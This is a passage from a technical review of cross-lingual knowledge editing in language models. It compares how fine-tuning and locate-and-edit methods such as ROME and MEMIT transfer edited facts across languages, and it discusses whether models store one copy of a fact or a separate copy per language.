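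Yang and colleagues also tested AdaLoRA, a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. It succeeded on 3% to 9% of editing prompts with the usual editing code and on 89% to 97% with ordinary training. But it scored much lower on rewordings, from 19% to 75%. FT-M scored higher on these in all six comparisons, from 35% to 92%. They suggest adding more training examples for each fact, since current editing uses only one question and answer.

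Fine-tuning results also depend on which layer is trained. Yang and colleagues tried 160 places to fine-tune in Llama 3 8B, five in each of its 32 layers. The edits succeeded almost everywhere, but they worked best on rewordings when made in the early layers and less well in the middle ones. Training several layers at once did so badly that the team dropped it. CLIKE's fine-tuning changed all the middle layers at once, which probably helps explain its low scores on rewordings.

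These experiments show that "fine-tuning" covers methods that succeed on almost every editing prompt and methods that succeed on almost none. The experiments measured success in English, so they don't show that better training would also improve transfer to other languages.

The fine-tuning results in Bi-ZsRE, the English and Chinese test set from 2023, are mostly of the second kind. Wang and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could move each weight. By exact match, their English edits succeeded in only 0.48% to 13.11% of cases across four models, so they left fine-tuning out of their discussion of transfer. On Baichuan2-7B, the score was 0.48% on the editing prompts and 3.47% on the Chinese questions, so most of the Chinese score can't reflect transfer.

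However, fine-tuning did affect the models' Chinese. English edits made by fine-tuning changed about 68% of Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B's answers to unrelated Chinese questions, compared with 15% for ROME. The fine-tuned model gave the new fact in Chinese in only 0.10% of cases.

Beniwal and colleagues found that, in their two-label test, fine-tuning performed about as well across languages as two learned editors, MEND and KnowledgeEditor. They didn't test any locate-and-edit methods, partly because ROME and MEMIT weren't available for all the kinds of model they used. Scores near chance can also make a weak method look similar to a strong one. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how fine-tuning compares with ROME.

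### When editing breaks the model

Green and colleagues built BabelEdits, a test set of 13,366 facts in 60 languages. The facts come from BabelNet, a multilingual database of concepts and names. Machine translation often gets names wrong, so the team marked the names in each English sentence before translating it, then replaced them with names from BabelNet. Native speakers of six languages compared the results with ordinary machine translations without knowing which was which. Their preference for the marked versions ranged from 56% of cases in Russian to 90% in French.

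The team edited up to 1,042 facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then tested the models in English and ten other languages, from German to Quechua. For each method they searched for the layer and settings that gave the best average result across languages, so no method had to rely on settings chosen for English.

Their reliability score measures how much an edit raises the probability of the new answer. If p is that probability before the edit and p′ the probability after it, the score is

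(p′ − p) / (1 − p).

Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 2% before the edit and 51% after it. The edit raised the probability by 49 of a possible 98 percentage points, so it scores 0.50, or 50 on the scale used below. An edit with no effect scores zero, whatever the starting probability.

The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after 100 successive English edits. Reliability is averaged over all 11 languages, including English. XQuAD tests whether the model still works by having it answer questions about a passage, here in Arabic, German, English and Chinese.

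| Method | Average reliability | XQuAD score |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 29.60 |
| FT-M | 21.94 | 20.00 |
| FT-L | 1.59 | 18.07 |
| r-ROME | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 9.33 | 29.60 |

r-ROME, a version of ROME meant to do less damage, broke the model, which researchers call model collapse. The model's XQuAD score fell from 29.60 to zero, and after all 1,042 edits, r-ROME's reliability was zero in English too. We can't tell from a collapsed model whether there is a language barrier, so the reliability scores don't establish that fine-tuning edits cross languages and ROME edits don't.

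FT-M also broke the model, but more slowly. Its XQuAD score fell to 1.58 after 500 edits and 0.36 after 1,042, yet its average reliability was still 19.51 at the end. A model can therefore keep favouring the new answers after it has lost most of its ability to answer other questions. The damage appeared smaller on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, because choosing a letter doesn't require the model to write an answer. Its accuracy there was still 68% after 500 edits, compared with 74% before editing.

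The averages hide large differences between languages. These are the reliability scores after all 1,042 English edits:

| Method | English | Italian | German | French | Chinese | Japanese | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 63.77 | 33.78 | 30.52 | 25.87 | 11.42 | 8.42 | 0.33 |
| GRACE | 99.08 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, averages 9.26 over the 11 languages, but nearly all of that comes from English. Over the other ten languages, GRACE averages about 0.3 and FT-M about 15.

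### One edit at a time

Collapse is less of a problem when each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model. Green and colleagues also tested this setup, using perplexity to check for damage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means the edit has harmed the model. The table shows results for English edits to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Average reliability | Rise in perplexity |
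|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 37.10 | 3.37 |
| r-ROME | 29.76 | 6.00 |
| FT-L | 7.70 | 0.89 |
| GRACE | 46.19 | about 86,500 |

GRACE has the highest reliability but damages the model most. It is supposed to apply a stored edit only when a question matches it, but here the matching rule was so loose that it applied one to almost every input. A model that answers "Rome" to nearly everything will also answer "Rome" when asked in Chinese about the Eiffel Tower, so collapse can produce a high transfer score as well as a low one.

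The useful comparison is therefore between FT-M and r-ROME. FT-M scored higher for all 11 editing languages, averaging 28.87 overall against r-ROME's 16.24. These averages include results in the editing language itself, so FT-M's lead could in principle come from English edits working better in English.

That is unlikely. FT-M can't have scored more than 100 in English, so it must have averaged at least 30.8 in the other ten languages. For r-ROME to match this average, its English score would have to be about 19 or lower, meaning its English edits worked worse in English than in the other languages. That is hard to believe, so FT-M's edits almost certainly reached the other languages more strongly. It is unclear how much of the lead was already there in English, because the published averages don't separate the languages.

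On Gemma 2 9B, FT-M had a larger lead for English edits, scoring 36.12 against r-ROME's 13.90. But the r-ROME edits raised perplexity by more than eight million on average, so the gap is mostly due to another model collapse.

A single edit can also damage a model in only some languages. Green and colleagues looked for the most harmful FT-M edits to Llama 3.1 8B. One edit made in Japanese disabled the model in many languages. Another, made in German, harmed its English much less than its other languages, so checking only English would have missed most of the damage. After such an edit, a low score in Arabic could look like failed transfer when the edit has actually broken the model's Arabic. Researchers can rule this out only by testing the model's general ability in each test language.

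### Edits that worked about equally well in English

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a fair test in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*. They made single edits with FT-L, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT as baselines for their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour one baseline over another. The facts came from a version of ZsRE translated into 11 other languages. The table shows F1 scores for English edits, and its last five columns are for rewordings.

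| Model | Method | Editing prompt | English | German | French | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | FT-M | 99.96 | 95.53 | 68.15 | 62.28 | 56.87 | 56.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 95.44 | 89.59 | 63.80 | 59.40 | 48.68 | 52.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 96.36 | 85.13 | 58.91 | 54.47 | 45.06 | 50.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | FT-L | 52.92 | 49.60 | 38.87 | 39.12 | 37.18 | 51.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FT-M | 100.00 | 99.26 | 73.67 | 67.06 | 65.35 | 64.09 |
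| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 96.92 | 90.32 | 59.12 | 55.96 | 51.16 | 59.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.44 | 93.67 | 61.05 | 57.48 | 51.49 | 59.13 |

FT-M beats ROME and MEMIT in all 11 other languages on both models, the reverse of the order in CLIKE. The most likely reason is that FT-M is a better form of fine-tuning, since here it also beats ROME on English rewordings.

As with Bi-ZsRE, the F1 scores exaggerate how much transfer there was. FT-L's edits had little effect on Llama 2, yet it scored 51.71 in Chinese, so a method can apparently score about that much without transfer. ROME's Chinese score was slightly lower and is therefore no evidence of transfer, while FT-M's was only about five points higher than FT-L's.

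FT-L can serve as a rough stand-in for an unedited Llama 2 in the other languages too. For English, a better floor is the 40.67 that FT-L scored on English rewordings after edits made in Chinese. Measured from these floors, FT-M gained about 55 points on English rewordings and 29 points on German ones, so about 53% of the English gain carried over. The same calculation for each method gives these shares:

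| Method | German | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53% | 42% | 36% |
| MEMIT | 51% | 41% | 24% |
| ROME | 45% | 35% | 18% |

FT-M's lead over MEMIT almost disappears in German and French, so most of it was already there in English, but FT-M keeps a clear lead in Turkish. FT-M leads ROME in all three languages, most of all in Turkish, where its share is twice ROME's. The exact percentages are uncertain because FT-L did change the model a little.

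The results for Qwen2.5 are stronger evidence of a difference in transfer. FT-M and ROME edits both succeeded almost every time, and FT-M led by only 5.6 points on English rewordings. Its lead grew to 12.6 points in German and 13.9 in Turkish, though it was only 5.0 in Chinese. The pattern was similar in the other direction, from Chinese to English. Both methods scored above 99 on the Chinese editing prompts, but on English rewordings FT-M scored 52.80 and ROME scored 45.31.

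Some of FT-M's extra transfer on Qwen2.5 may come from a less precise edit. FT-M's locality score on unrelated German questions was 83.27, compared with 97.32 for ROME. An edit that makes the new answer more likely in many contexts will also make it more likely in German. This explanation is weaker for Llama 2, where FT-M scored 96.24 and ROME scored 97.57.

But the unrelated questions may miss the most relevant kind of side effect. They generally concern a different subject and a different relation, so they wouldn't reveal an edit that made "Rome" the answer for every landmark. Plain fine-tuning did something like this to GPT-J. Ruling this out here would require asking the edited models in German about the Louvre as well as the Eiffel Tower.

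FT-M's advantage over ROME is probably real, since it appears in two studies with different scoring methods and on three models that still worked after the edits. Its advantage over MEMIT is less certain, because on Llama 2 much of it comes from better performance on English rewordings. CLIKE's lower scores for fine-tuning seem to reflect a poor training method, and the collapse of r-ROME after 100 edits is not evidence about transfer.

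How far an edit spreads depends more on the languages involved than on the choice between these methods. With both families, English edits transfer best to other European languages and much less to Chinese. In Thai, all four of Wu and colleagues' methods scored between 35.4 and 36.9 on Llama 2, including FT-L, whose edits mostly failed in English. FT-M and ROME edits worked well in English but had no visible effect in Thai, so the failure to transfer can't be specific to locate-and-edit methods.

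## Why does a locate-and-edit update fail to reach another language?

A locate-and-edit method builds its weight change from keys and residuals that come from the editing language. A question in another language usually produces a different key, so the edited layer adds only part of the residual to its output, and in Hindi or Urdu it adds almost none. Verma and colleagues derive this from the methods' formulas. They argue that the residual's direction is an even bigger obstacle, because an edit made in Hindi would produce a residual that points in a different direction from the English one. The evidence for that is mixed, because rewording an English sentence produces much of the same mismatch, and the size of the mismatch poorly predicts whether an edit works.

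### The change ROME makes

Let W be the second matrix of the MLP that ROME edits. In the Eiffel Tower example, k₁ is the key for the tower's English name, and v₁ is the new value that makes the model answer "Rome". Before the edit, the layer returns Wk₁ for this key, so the residual is

r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁

ROME's change ΔW has to satisfy ΔWk₁ = r₁ while disturbing other keys as little as possible. ROME measures the disturbance with a matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over the keys k of ordinary text. (The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so kkᵀ is a square table holding the product of every pair of entries in k.) Verma and colleagues computed C from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. The change with the least disturbance is

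ΔW = r₁ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale, so that multiplying ΔW by k₁ gives r₁. Inverting C reduces the weight of directions that ordinary keys use heavily and raises the weight of those they seldom use. ROME therefore ties the edit to unusual features of the tower's key, which helps protect facts about other subjects.

Whatever text the model reads, the edit can only add a multiple of r₁, possibly negative, to this layer's output. This is because k₁ᵀC⁻¹k is a single number for any key k, so ΔWk is r₁ multiplied by a number.

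### How much of the edit arrives

Now let k₂ be the key for the tower's name in the test language. After the English edit, the layer's output for this key is

Wk₂ + αr₁, where α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

If the two names produce the same key, α is 1 and the edit adds the whole residual. If the keys do not overlap in the directions that C⁻¹ emphasises, α is 0 and the edit has no effect at this layer.

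Verma and colleagues measured α in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. It peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. At layer 20, where they made their ROME edits, α averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. An English edit therefore adds about a fifth of its residual when the subject's name is in German, and about a fortieth when it is in Hindi.

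This ranking doesn't follow language families, since Hindi and Urdu are related to English but Chinese isn't. Verma and colleagues suggest that word order matters, because English and Chinese both put the verb between subject and object. Four test languages are too few to check this.

Keys can also change greatly within one language. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, reworded the subjects of English facts, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", and compared the keys in Llama 2 with a similarity score that also uses C⁻¹. The score generally fell from 1 to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61%. Most edits still worked, so a low α doesn't always prevent an edit from taking effect.

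### Many edits at once

MEMIT uses a similar formula for a batch of facts. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts in the batch, and the columns of R₁ are their residuals, the change is

ΔW = R₁K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

At a test-language key, the update adds a weighted mixture of all the residuals in the batch. Ideally, a Hindi question about the Eiffel Tower would receive only the tower's residual. Verma and colleagues compared the overall size of the weights on other facts' residuals with that of the weights on the correct ones. The ratio was between 4 and 5 for German and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu.

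Their batches held 50 facts, so each question has one right residual and 49 wrong ones. If all 50 weights were equal in size, the ratio would be √49, or 7. The ratio is higher than that in Hindi and Urdu, so a typical wrong residual gets more weight than the right one in those languages.

AlphaEdit constrains MEMIT's change by multiplying it on the right by a matrix P, so P acts only on incoming keys. P can change how much each residual contributes to the mixture, but not the residuals' directions.

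### The gap from an edit in the test language

To judge what arrives, Verma and colleagues compared it with an edit made directly in the test language. Let v₂ be the value such an edit would aim for, and let r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂ be its residual. The English edit has already added αr₁, so the remaining gap is

g = r₂ − αr₁

The next step splits r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥, where γ = (r₂ · r₁) / ‖r₁‖²

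Here ‖r₁‖ is the length of r₁, and r⊥ is the orthogonal part. Substituting this into the gap gives

g = (γ − α)r₁ + r⊥

The two terms are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. Dividing by ‖r₁‖² expresses the result relative to the English residual:

‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + (‖r⊥‖ / ‖r₁‖)²

Changing α could correct the error in amount, (γ − α)², but cannot reduce the other term, which is an error in direction.

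For German at layer 20, the average α is 0.212, the average γ is 0.470, and the average relative length of the orthogonal part is 0.913. The squared gap is 0.258² + 0.913², which is 0.07 + 0.83, or about 0.90. For Hindi, it is 0.206² + 0.901², or about 0.85. These sums are only illustrative, because the square of an average differs from the average of the squares.

The last column of the table shows the same calculation with α set to zero, as if there had been no edit.

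| Test language | α | γ | Orthogonal part | Squared gap | Squared gap with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The orthogonal part accounts for over 90% of the squared gap in every language, which is why Verma and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. But it is about as large in German as in Hindi, so it can't explain why German does better. The share of the squared gap that the edit removes varies much more between languages, from about 15% in German to 4% in Chinese and 1% in Hindi and Urdu.

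### Could another layer or a correction close it?

A poorly chosen layer might exaggerate the orthogonal part. To check, Verma and colleagues computed it for 82 facts at seven layers between 4 and 28, then picked the layer where it was smallest for each fact and language. Its average relative length fell from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80. The lower figures are optimistic because choosing the layer required the test-language residual, which someone editing only in English wouldn't have. Picking the lowest of seven noisy measurements also lowers the average somewhat, even if no layer is truly better. The best layer varied widely between facts, so the mismatch doesn't come from one bad choice of layer.

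They then tested whether a correction could turn the English residual into the one for the test language. They trained three kinds of predictor on 60% of the facts and tested them on the rest: a linear map, a small neural network and a method that averages the most similar known cases. At layer 20, the best predictor explained only 3.6% of the variance in German residuals, 2.8% in Chinese, 1.2% in Hindi and 0.8% in Urdu.

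This seems hard to reconcile with a γ of 0.470 for German, which means German and English residuals have a good deal in common. One possible explanation is that all residuals share a general direction, regardless of the fact. That would raise γ without helping a predictor, because variance measures only how residuals differ from their average.

The 96% figure is also specific to these predictors. They used compressed residuals that kept at most 100 of 4,096 components, and the compression may account for some of the unexplained variance. The study also didn't test how well the residual for one English sentence predicts the residual for a paraphrase. If that prediction fails too, the problem isn't specific to translation.

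The limit applies only to corrections that use the English residual alone. A method that also used the translated question and answer could do better. The simplest such method is to repeat the edit in the test language.

### Two wordings in the same language

The residuals here have 4,096 entries. Two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. From the layer-20 averages, the cosine between English and test-language residuals is about 0.46 for German, 0.29 for Chinese, 0.25 for Hindi and 0.22 for Urdu. Even the Urdu residuals are therefore far more similar to the English ones than random vectors would be.

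Two vectors can also match fairly closely even when each has a large part orthogonal to the other. If their cosine is 0.46, the component of each at right angles to the other is nearly 90% as long as the vector itself. To tell whether translation causes the mismatch, we need to know how large the mismatch is between two sentences in the same language.

Verma and colleagues made this comparison for 21 facts. For each fact, they computed residuals for an English paraphrase, a reversed English sentence (such as "Y is the capital of X" in place of "The capital of X is Y") and translations. The cosines in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from Verma and colleagues' averages.

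| Compared with the original English sentence | γ | Orthogonal part | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 | 0.61 |
| English, reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 | 0.24 |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 | 0.20 |

Even paraphrasing a sentence in English produces an orthogonal part of 0.718. The square of this value is between half and three fifths of the squared values for Chinese, Hindi and Urdu. The German figure is almost the same as that for reversed English. By cosine, German residuals are nearly as close to the original as those of an English paraphrase.

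Language still has an effect. The orthogonal part was larger in Chinese, Hindi and Urdu than for the English paraphrase, by 0.246 on average (95% confidence interval 0.177 to 0.322). The difference in cosine was even larger, with 0.61 for the paraphrase and between 0.20 and 0.36 for the three languages. The exact sizes are uncertain because the experiment used only 21 facts, all of a kind that can be reversed. But it supports a directional barrier between English and these three languages, and gives little sign of one between English and German.

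### Does a larger gap mean a worse result?

If the gap explains failed transfer, edits with larger gaps should work less well. German and Hindi don't fit this. German's squared gap is slightly larger than Hindi's (0.90 versus 0.85), yet ROME's English edits had an efficacy of 72.62% in German and 49.61% in Hindi.

Verma and colleagues also compared the gap with the model's behaviour on each fact. They measured how much an edit made in the test language raised the log-probability of the new answer, and subtracted the rise that the English edit produced. This shortfall correlated positively but weakly with the gap, at 0.10 to 0.18 by one measure and 0.11 to 0.22 by another. A linear correlation of 0.18 means the gap accounts for about 3% of the variation in the shortfall.

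One reason may be that the gap measures the distance to one particular solution, the v₂ that ROME finds by a search. Many other values might also make the model give the new answer in German. The English edit only has to move the layer's output in some direction that makes the new answer more likely, so it doesn't have to reproduce v₂. The rest of the gap may hardly matter, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap can occur with a small loss in performance.

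Other editing research suggests that a residual can be much simpler than ROME's. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) builds the residual for each fact from only two directions, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that makes the old answer less likely. The edits still succeed at a high rate and do less damage to other facts. Much of an ordinary residual's length may therefore have little to do with the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method searches for a new pair of directions for every fact, which gives it a lot of freedom.

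ROME's efficacy in English was only 50.78%, which is a more serious problem for the test because in English the edit adds exactly the right residual and the gap should be almost zero. Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked almost every time on GPT-2 XL, so these runs seem to have gone badly for some reason other than language.

### A better measure than efficacy

Efficacy is also hard to interpret here. Verma and colleagues also report the margin, the logarithm of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's, which rises when an edit moves the model towards the new answer. On average, ROME's English edits raised the margin by 0.38 in German but lowered it by 0.02 in Hindi. The edits therefore had almost no average effect in Hindi despite an efficacy of about 50%, and an unedited model might score about as high.

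This overturns the much lower floor that MEMIT's scores suggested earlier. MEMIT's edits lowered the margin in all five languages, by 6.8 in English and 0.57 in Hindi, so they pushed the model away from the new answer. Its scores are probably below those of an unedited model and can't serve as a floor.

AlphaEdit's margins are again the clearest evidence of transfer. Converted from logarithms, they show how many times larger the ratio of new-answer to old-answer probability typically became after an English edit to Llama-3.1-8B:

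| Test language | Change in margin | Ratio multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.86 | 2,600 |
| German | 4.63 | 100 |
| Hindi | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | 0.16 | 1.2 |

AlphaEdit's efficacy of 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese looks like very little transfer, so it isn't good evidence that English edits often weaken the old answer in those languages. This interpretation also agrees better with the exact-match studies, in which few English edits worked in Chinese.

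The sharp drop from German to the other three languages matches the differences in α and γ, which are both highest for German, but not the total gap, which is about as large in German as elsewhere.

### Training the model to produce similar keys

A correlation can't show whether poor key matching causes the failure, so Verma and colleagues tried to improve the matching. They used contrastive training to make the model's internal vectors at the last token of the subject more alike for the same fact in two languages and less alike for other pairs. The training covered layers 16 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and used up to 2,000 facts from ZsRE. They mixed in ordinary next-word training on Wikipedia to limit the damage to the model.

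They then made new ROME edits in English at layer 20 and tested them on CounterFact. The gaps below are again calculated from averages.

| Test language | α before | α after | Squared gap before | Squared gap after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 72.62 | 61.17 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 49.61 | 50.19 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 46.70 | 59.22 |
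| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 33.59 | 39.51 |

The training greatly increased α in every language, but efficacy fell in German, hardly changed in Hindi and rose in Urdu and Chinese. Verma and colleagues conclude that matching keys are necessary but not sufficient for transfer.

Another difficulty is that their formula makes the gap smallest when α equals γ, but training pushed α well past γ in all four languages. As a result, the squared gap grew in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, where efficacy held steady or rose, and shrank slightly in German, where efficacy fell. In each language, the gap moved in the wrong direction to explain the efficacy result.

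After the training, the average effect of an English edit on the margin rose from 0.24 to 1.45 in English and from 0.38 to 1.18 in German. The German effect was about 81% of the English one, close to the new α of 0.858, as we would expect if the English residual works about as well in German as in English once it arrives. In Hindi, the effect went from −0.02 to 0.00, even though more than 60% of the residual now arrived.

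The Hindi result is the study's best evidence that direction matters as well as amount. It probably arises because ROME fits the residual to make particular answer tokens more probable. Many names are spelled the same or nearly the same in English and German, but Hindi writes them in another script, with different tokens. A residual that promotes the English "Rome" may therefore also promote the German "Rom" but do nothing for the Hindi name. Verma and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

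A similar experiment within English had a more consistent result. Yan and colleagues added a small module trained to bring the keys of reworded subjects closer to the edited key. ROME's success rate rose from 61% to 88% on rewordings used in training, and from about 63% to 76% on new ones. Bringing the keys together therefore helps when the edit, question and answer are all in the same language, which fits the idea that the residual is the remaining problem in Hindi.

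The results of the contrastive training call for some caution because it changed the whole model, not only its keys. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 50% to 45% in English and from 45% to 37% in Urdu. Guessing would score about 33%. On Gemma-3-4B, the other model in the study, ROME's efficacy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and layer. The finding that a larger α left the Hindi margin unchanged therefore comes from a single model, which the training had somewhat damaged.

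### Comparing Chinese and English edits

Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes MEMIT made when they used it to edit facts from CLM-Bench into Llama3-8B in Chinese, in English and in both languages together. They flattened each change to the second MLP matrix at layer 12 into a vector. The cosine between the Chinese and English changes was only 0.027 to 0.042, for batches of 1 to 1,000 facts. The change from editing in both languages together was close to the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine above 0.976.

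They take the low cosine as the reason that edits don't transfer, but this cosine combines the two mismatches that Verma and colleagues separate. For a single fact, the change is a residual multiplied by a row of numbers computed from the key, so the cosine between two changes is the product of the cosine between their residuals and the cosine between their rows. Two moderate mismatches can therefore produce a very small cosine. In Verma and colleagues' Chinese results, the residual cosine is about 0.29 and α is 0.086, which gives a product of about 0.025. This comparison is rough because α isn't exactly the cosine between the rows and the two studies used different facts and layers.

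By the same reasoning, two English wordings of a fact could also produce weight changes with a low cosine. If their residuals had a cosine of 0.61 and their keys a similarity of 0.4, the weight changes would have a cosine of about 0.24. Hu and colleagues did not compare wordings within one language, so we can't tell from their study how much of the near-orthogonality comes from the difference between Chinese and English. They also looked at only one layer and one method.

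Finding that the changes add up is even less informative, because MEMIT's formula nearly guarantees it. When C is much larger than K₁K₁ᵀ, the change is close to R₁K₁ᵀC⁻¹. Each fact then contributes a separate term, so editing two sets of facts together gives the sum of the two changes, even if both sets are in English. When C is smaller, the changes still add up if the two sets of keys have little in common. The result therefore confirms at most that Chinese and English keys differ.

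### Where the analysis stops

This account applies to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and Verma and colleagues don't extend it to fine-tuning. A fine-tuning edit has no single residual computed in advance, and repeated training steps can change the matrix in many directions. FT-M can draw on the keys of every token in the training example, while ROME uses only the key of the subject's last token. This might give a question in another language more chances to match, and could partly explain why FT-M edits transfer somewhat better. But these formulas don't explain why FT-M's English edits failed in Thai.

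## Does failed transfer mean that each language has its own copy of a fact?

Failed transfer does not mean that each language has its own copy of a fact. An English edit would fail in Chinese if the model held a separate copy for each language, but it could also fail if both languages drew on a single copy and the edit missed it. Studies of how models recall facts suggest that languages use much of the same mechanism, though some facts may well have more than one copy. Anyone deleting a fact needs to know whether there is one copy to remove or dozens.

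### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose an edit made in English teaches a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the model still answers "Paris" when asked in Chinese. One explanation is that the model learned the fact separately from English and Chinese text and stored the two copies in different weights, so the edit changed only the English copy.

Another explanation is that the model stores the fact once, for all languages, but retrieves it differently depending on the language of the question. To answer in Chinese, the model has to recognise the tower's Chinese name and then produce the Chinese word for the city. The edit would have changed something in the process used for English.

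Another possibility is that the edit left the stored fact unchanged and added a new signal that overrides the old answer when the question is in English. This could happen whether the languages share one copy of the fact or each have their own.

| Explanation | Prediction for editing | Prediction for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Each language needs its own edit, however good the method | Each copy has to be deleted separately |
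| Shared store | A change to the store reaches every language, but a change to one route doesn't | One deletion could be enough, but blocking one route leaves the fact available through the others |
| Override | The edit spreads wherever its added signal is triggered | The old fact survives, even in the editing language |

### The case for separate copies

Wei and colleagues conclude that models use distinct parameters for different languages. They edited the same facts in several languages with MEMIT and compared the 100 neurons that changed most. The overlap was below 20% for every pair of languages, though it was higher among the Indo-European languages. They also found that Chinese edits to Vicuna damaged its Chinese much more than its English. Its fluency score, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 3.84 to 2.29 in Chinese and from 4.03 to 3.81 in English.

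An overlap below 20% can still be far above chance. The two models have about 11,000 neurons in each MLP layer, so two random sets of 100 would share only about one neuron, and an overlap of 10% would be ten times that.

Hu and colleagues go further and infer from their nearly orthogonal weight changes that Chinese and English knowledge occupies "disjoint subspaces". Their neuron counts fit this poorly. With 1,000 edits, the Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was just under 0.32. If the sets are the same size, nearly half of the neurons in each are also in the other, which matches the overlap of about 50% in their appendix. If they compared the top 5% of neurons, as they did for combined edits, chance would give an overlap of 5%. The overlap makes it hard to call the two sets disjoint, but it doesn't prove that the languages share facts, since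 a large batch of edits may change neurons involved in many unrelated facts.

Both arguments have a more basic problem, which is that a weight change shows where MEMIT wrote the new fact, not where the model kept the old one. Hu and colleagues also give an example in which the same fact is edited to one new answer in Chinese and another in English, and the model then answers differently in each language. The two edits could have produced this result even if the model began with one copy. Verma and colleagues, who studied the same kind of mismatch, say that it doesn't rule out shared multilingual representations.

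### Consistent answers without shared edits

Ifergan and colleagues make a more careful case by comparing two measures. Let K₁ be the set of facts that a model answers correctly in one language, and K₂ the set for another. Consistency is the share of facts known in the first language that the model also knows in the second:

consistency = |K₁ ∩ K₂| / |K₁|

Sharing is the proportion of successful edits in the first language after which the model also gives the false new answer in the second language. A model with a separate, correct copy of every fact in each language would have high consistency but no sharing.

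In every model they tested, the average fact was known in more languages than the average edit reached. For BLOOM, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, while sharing of MEMIT edits between them averaged 8.4%. The gap was smaller between languages with the same script, where Mistral averaged 54.7% for consistency and 37.6% for sharing.

Agreement between answers and the spread of edits can rank pairs of languages in opposite orders. Models' answers agreed more often between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which all use Cyrillic. But edits spread more among those three than between languages with different scripts. If agreement always came from a shared copy, we would expect the rankings to match.

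*Skill Issue* (2026) draws the strong conclusion from failed transfer that knowledge which seems consistent across languages is often "stored twice rather than shared".

Ifergan and colleagues chose facts that the model knew in the editing language, whether or not it knew them in the test language. Some edits may therefore have failed to transfer because the model never knew the fact in the test language, so there was no second copy to find. This can't explain the whole gap in BLOOM, where edits didn't transfer for most facts that the model knew in two scripts. Even if every transferred edit concerned a fact known in both languages, only 8.4 out of every 36 such facts would have transferred, or about 23%.

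Failed transfer does not clearly show that each language has its own copy of a fact. After successful ROME edits in English, Mistral gave the new answer to only 66% of English rewordings. By the same reasoning, the model would have separate copies of a fact for different English sentences. Yan and colleagues also found that "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" produce quite different keys, but few people would say that a model stores Slovenia's capital once for each name. The sharing measure depends on how far an edit reaches as well as on how the model stores the fact.

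The effect of script is ambiguous in the same way. A model might learn separate copies of a fact because the same name looks different in Russian and English text. Or it might hold one copy, while the edit promotes answer tokens that exist in only one script. A finding by Ifergan and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility. Edits to birth and death years transferred well, while edits to the names of authors and film directors transferred less. Years are usually written with the same digits in many languages, whereas names change with the script. There are too many possible years for lucky guesses to explain how well those edits transferred.

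If a model knew a fact in a Cyrillic-script language, the chance that it also knew it in a Latin-script one was about 40% to 60%, compared with 10% to 20% the other way round. Both figures have the same numerator, |K₁ ∩ K₂|, the number of facts known in both languages, so they differ mainly because the models know several times as many facts in the Latin-script languages. The difference is therefore probably not evidence about the direction of transfer, though Ifergan and colleagues suggest that knowledge passes more easily from Cyrillic to Latin.

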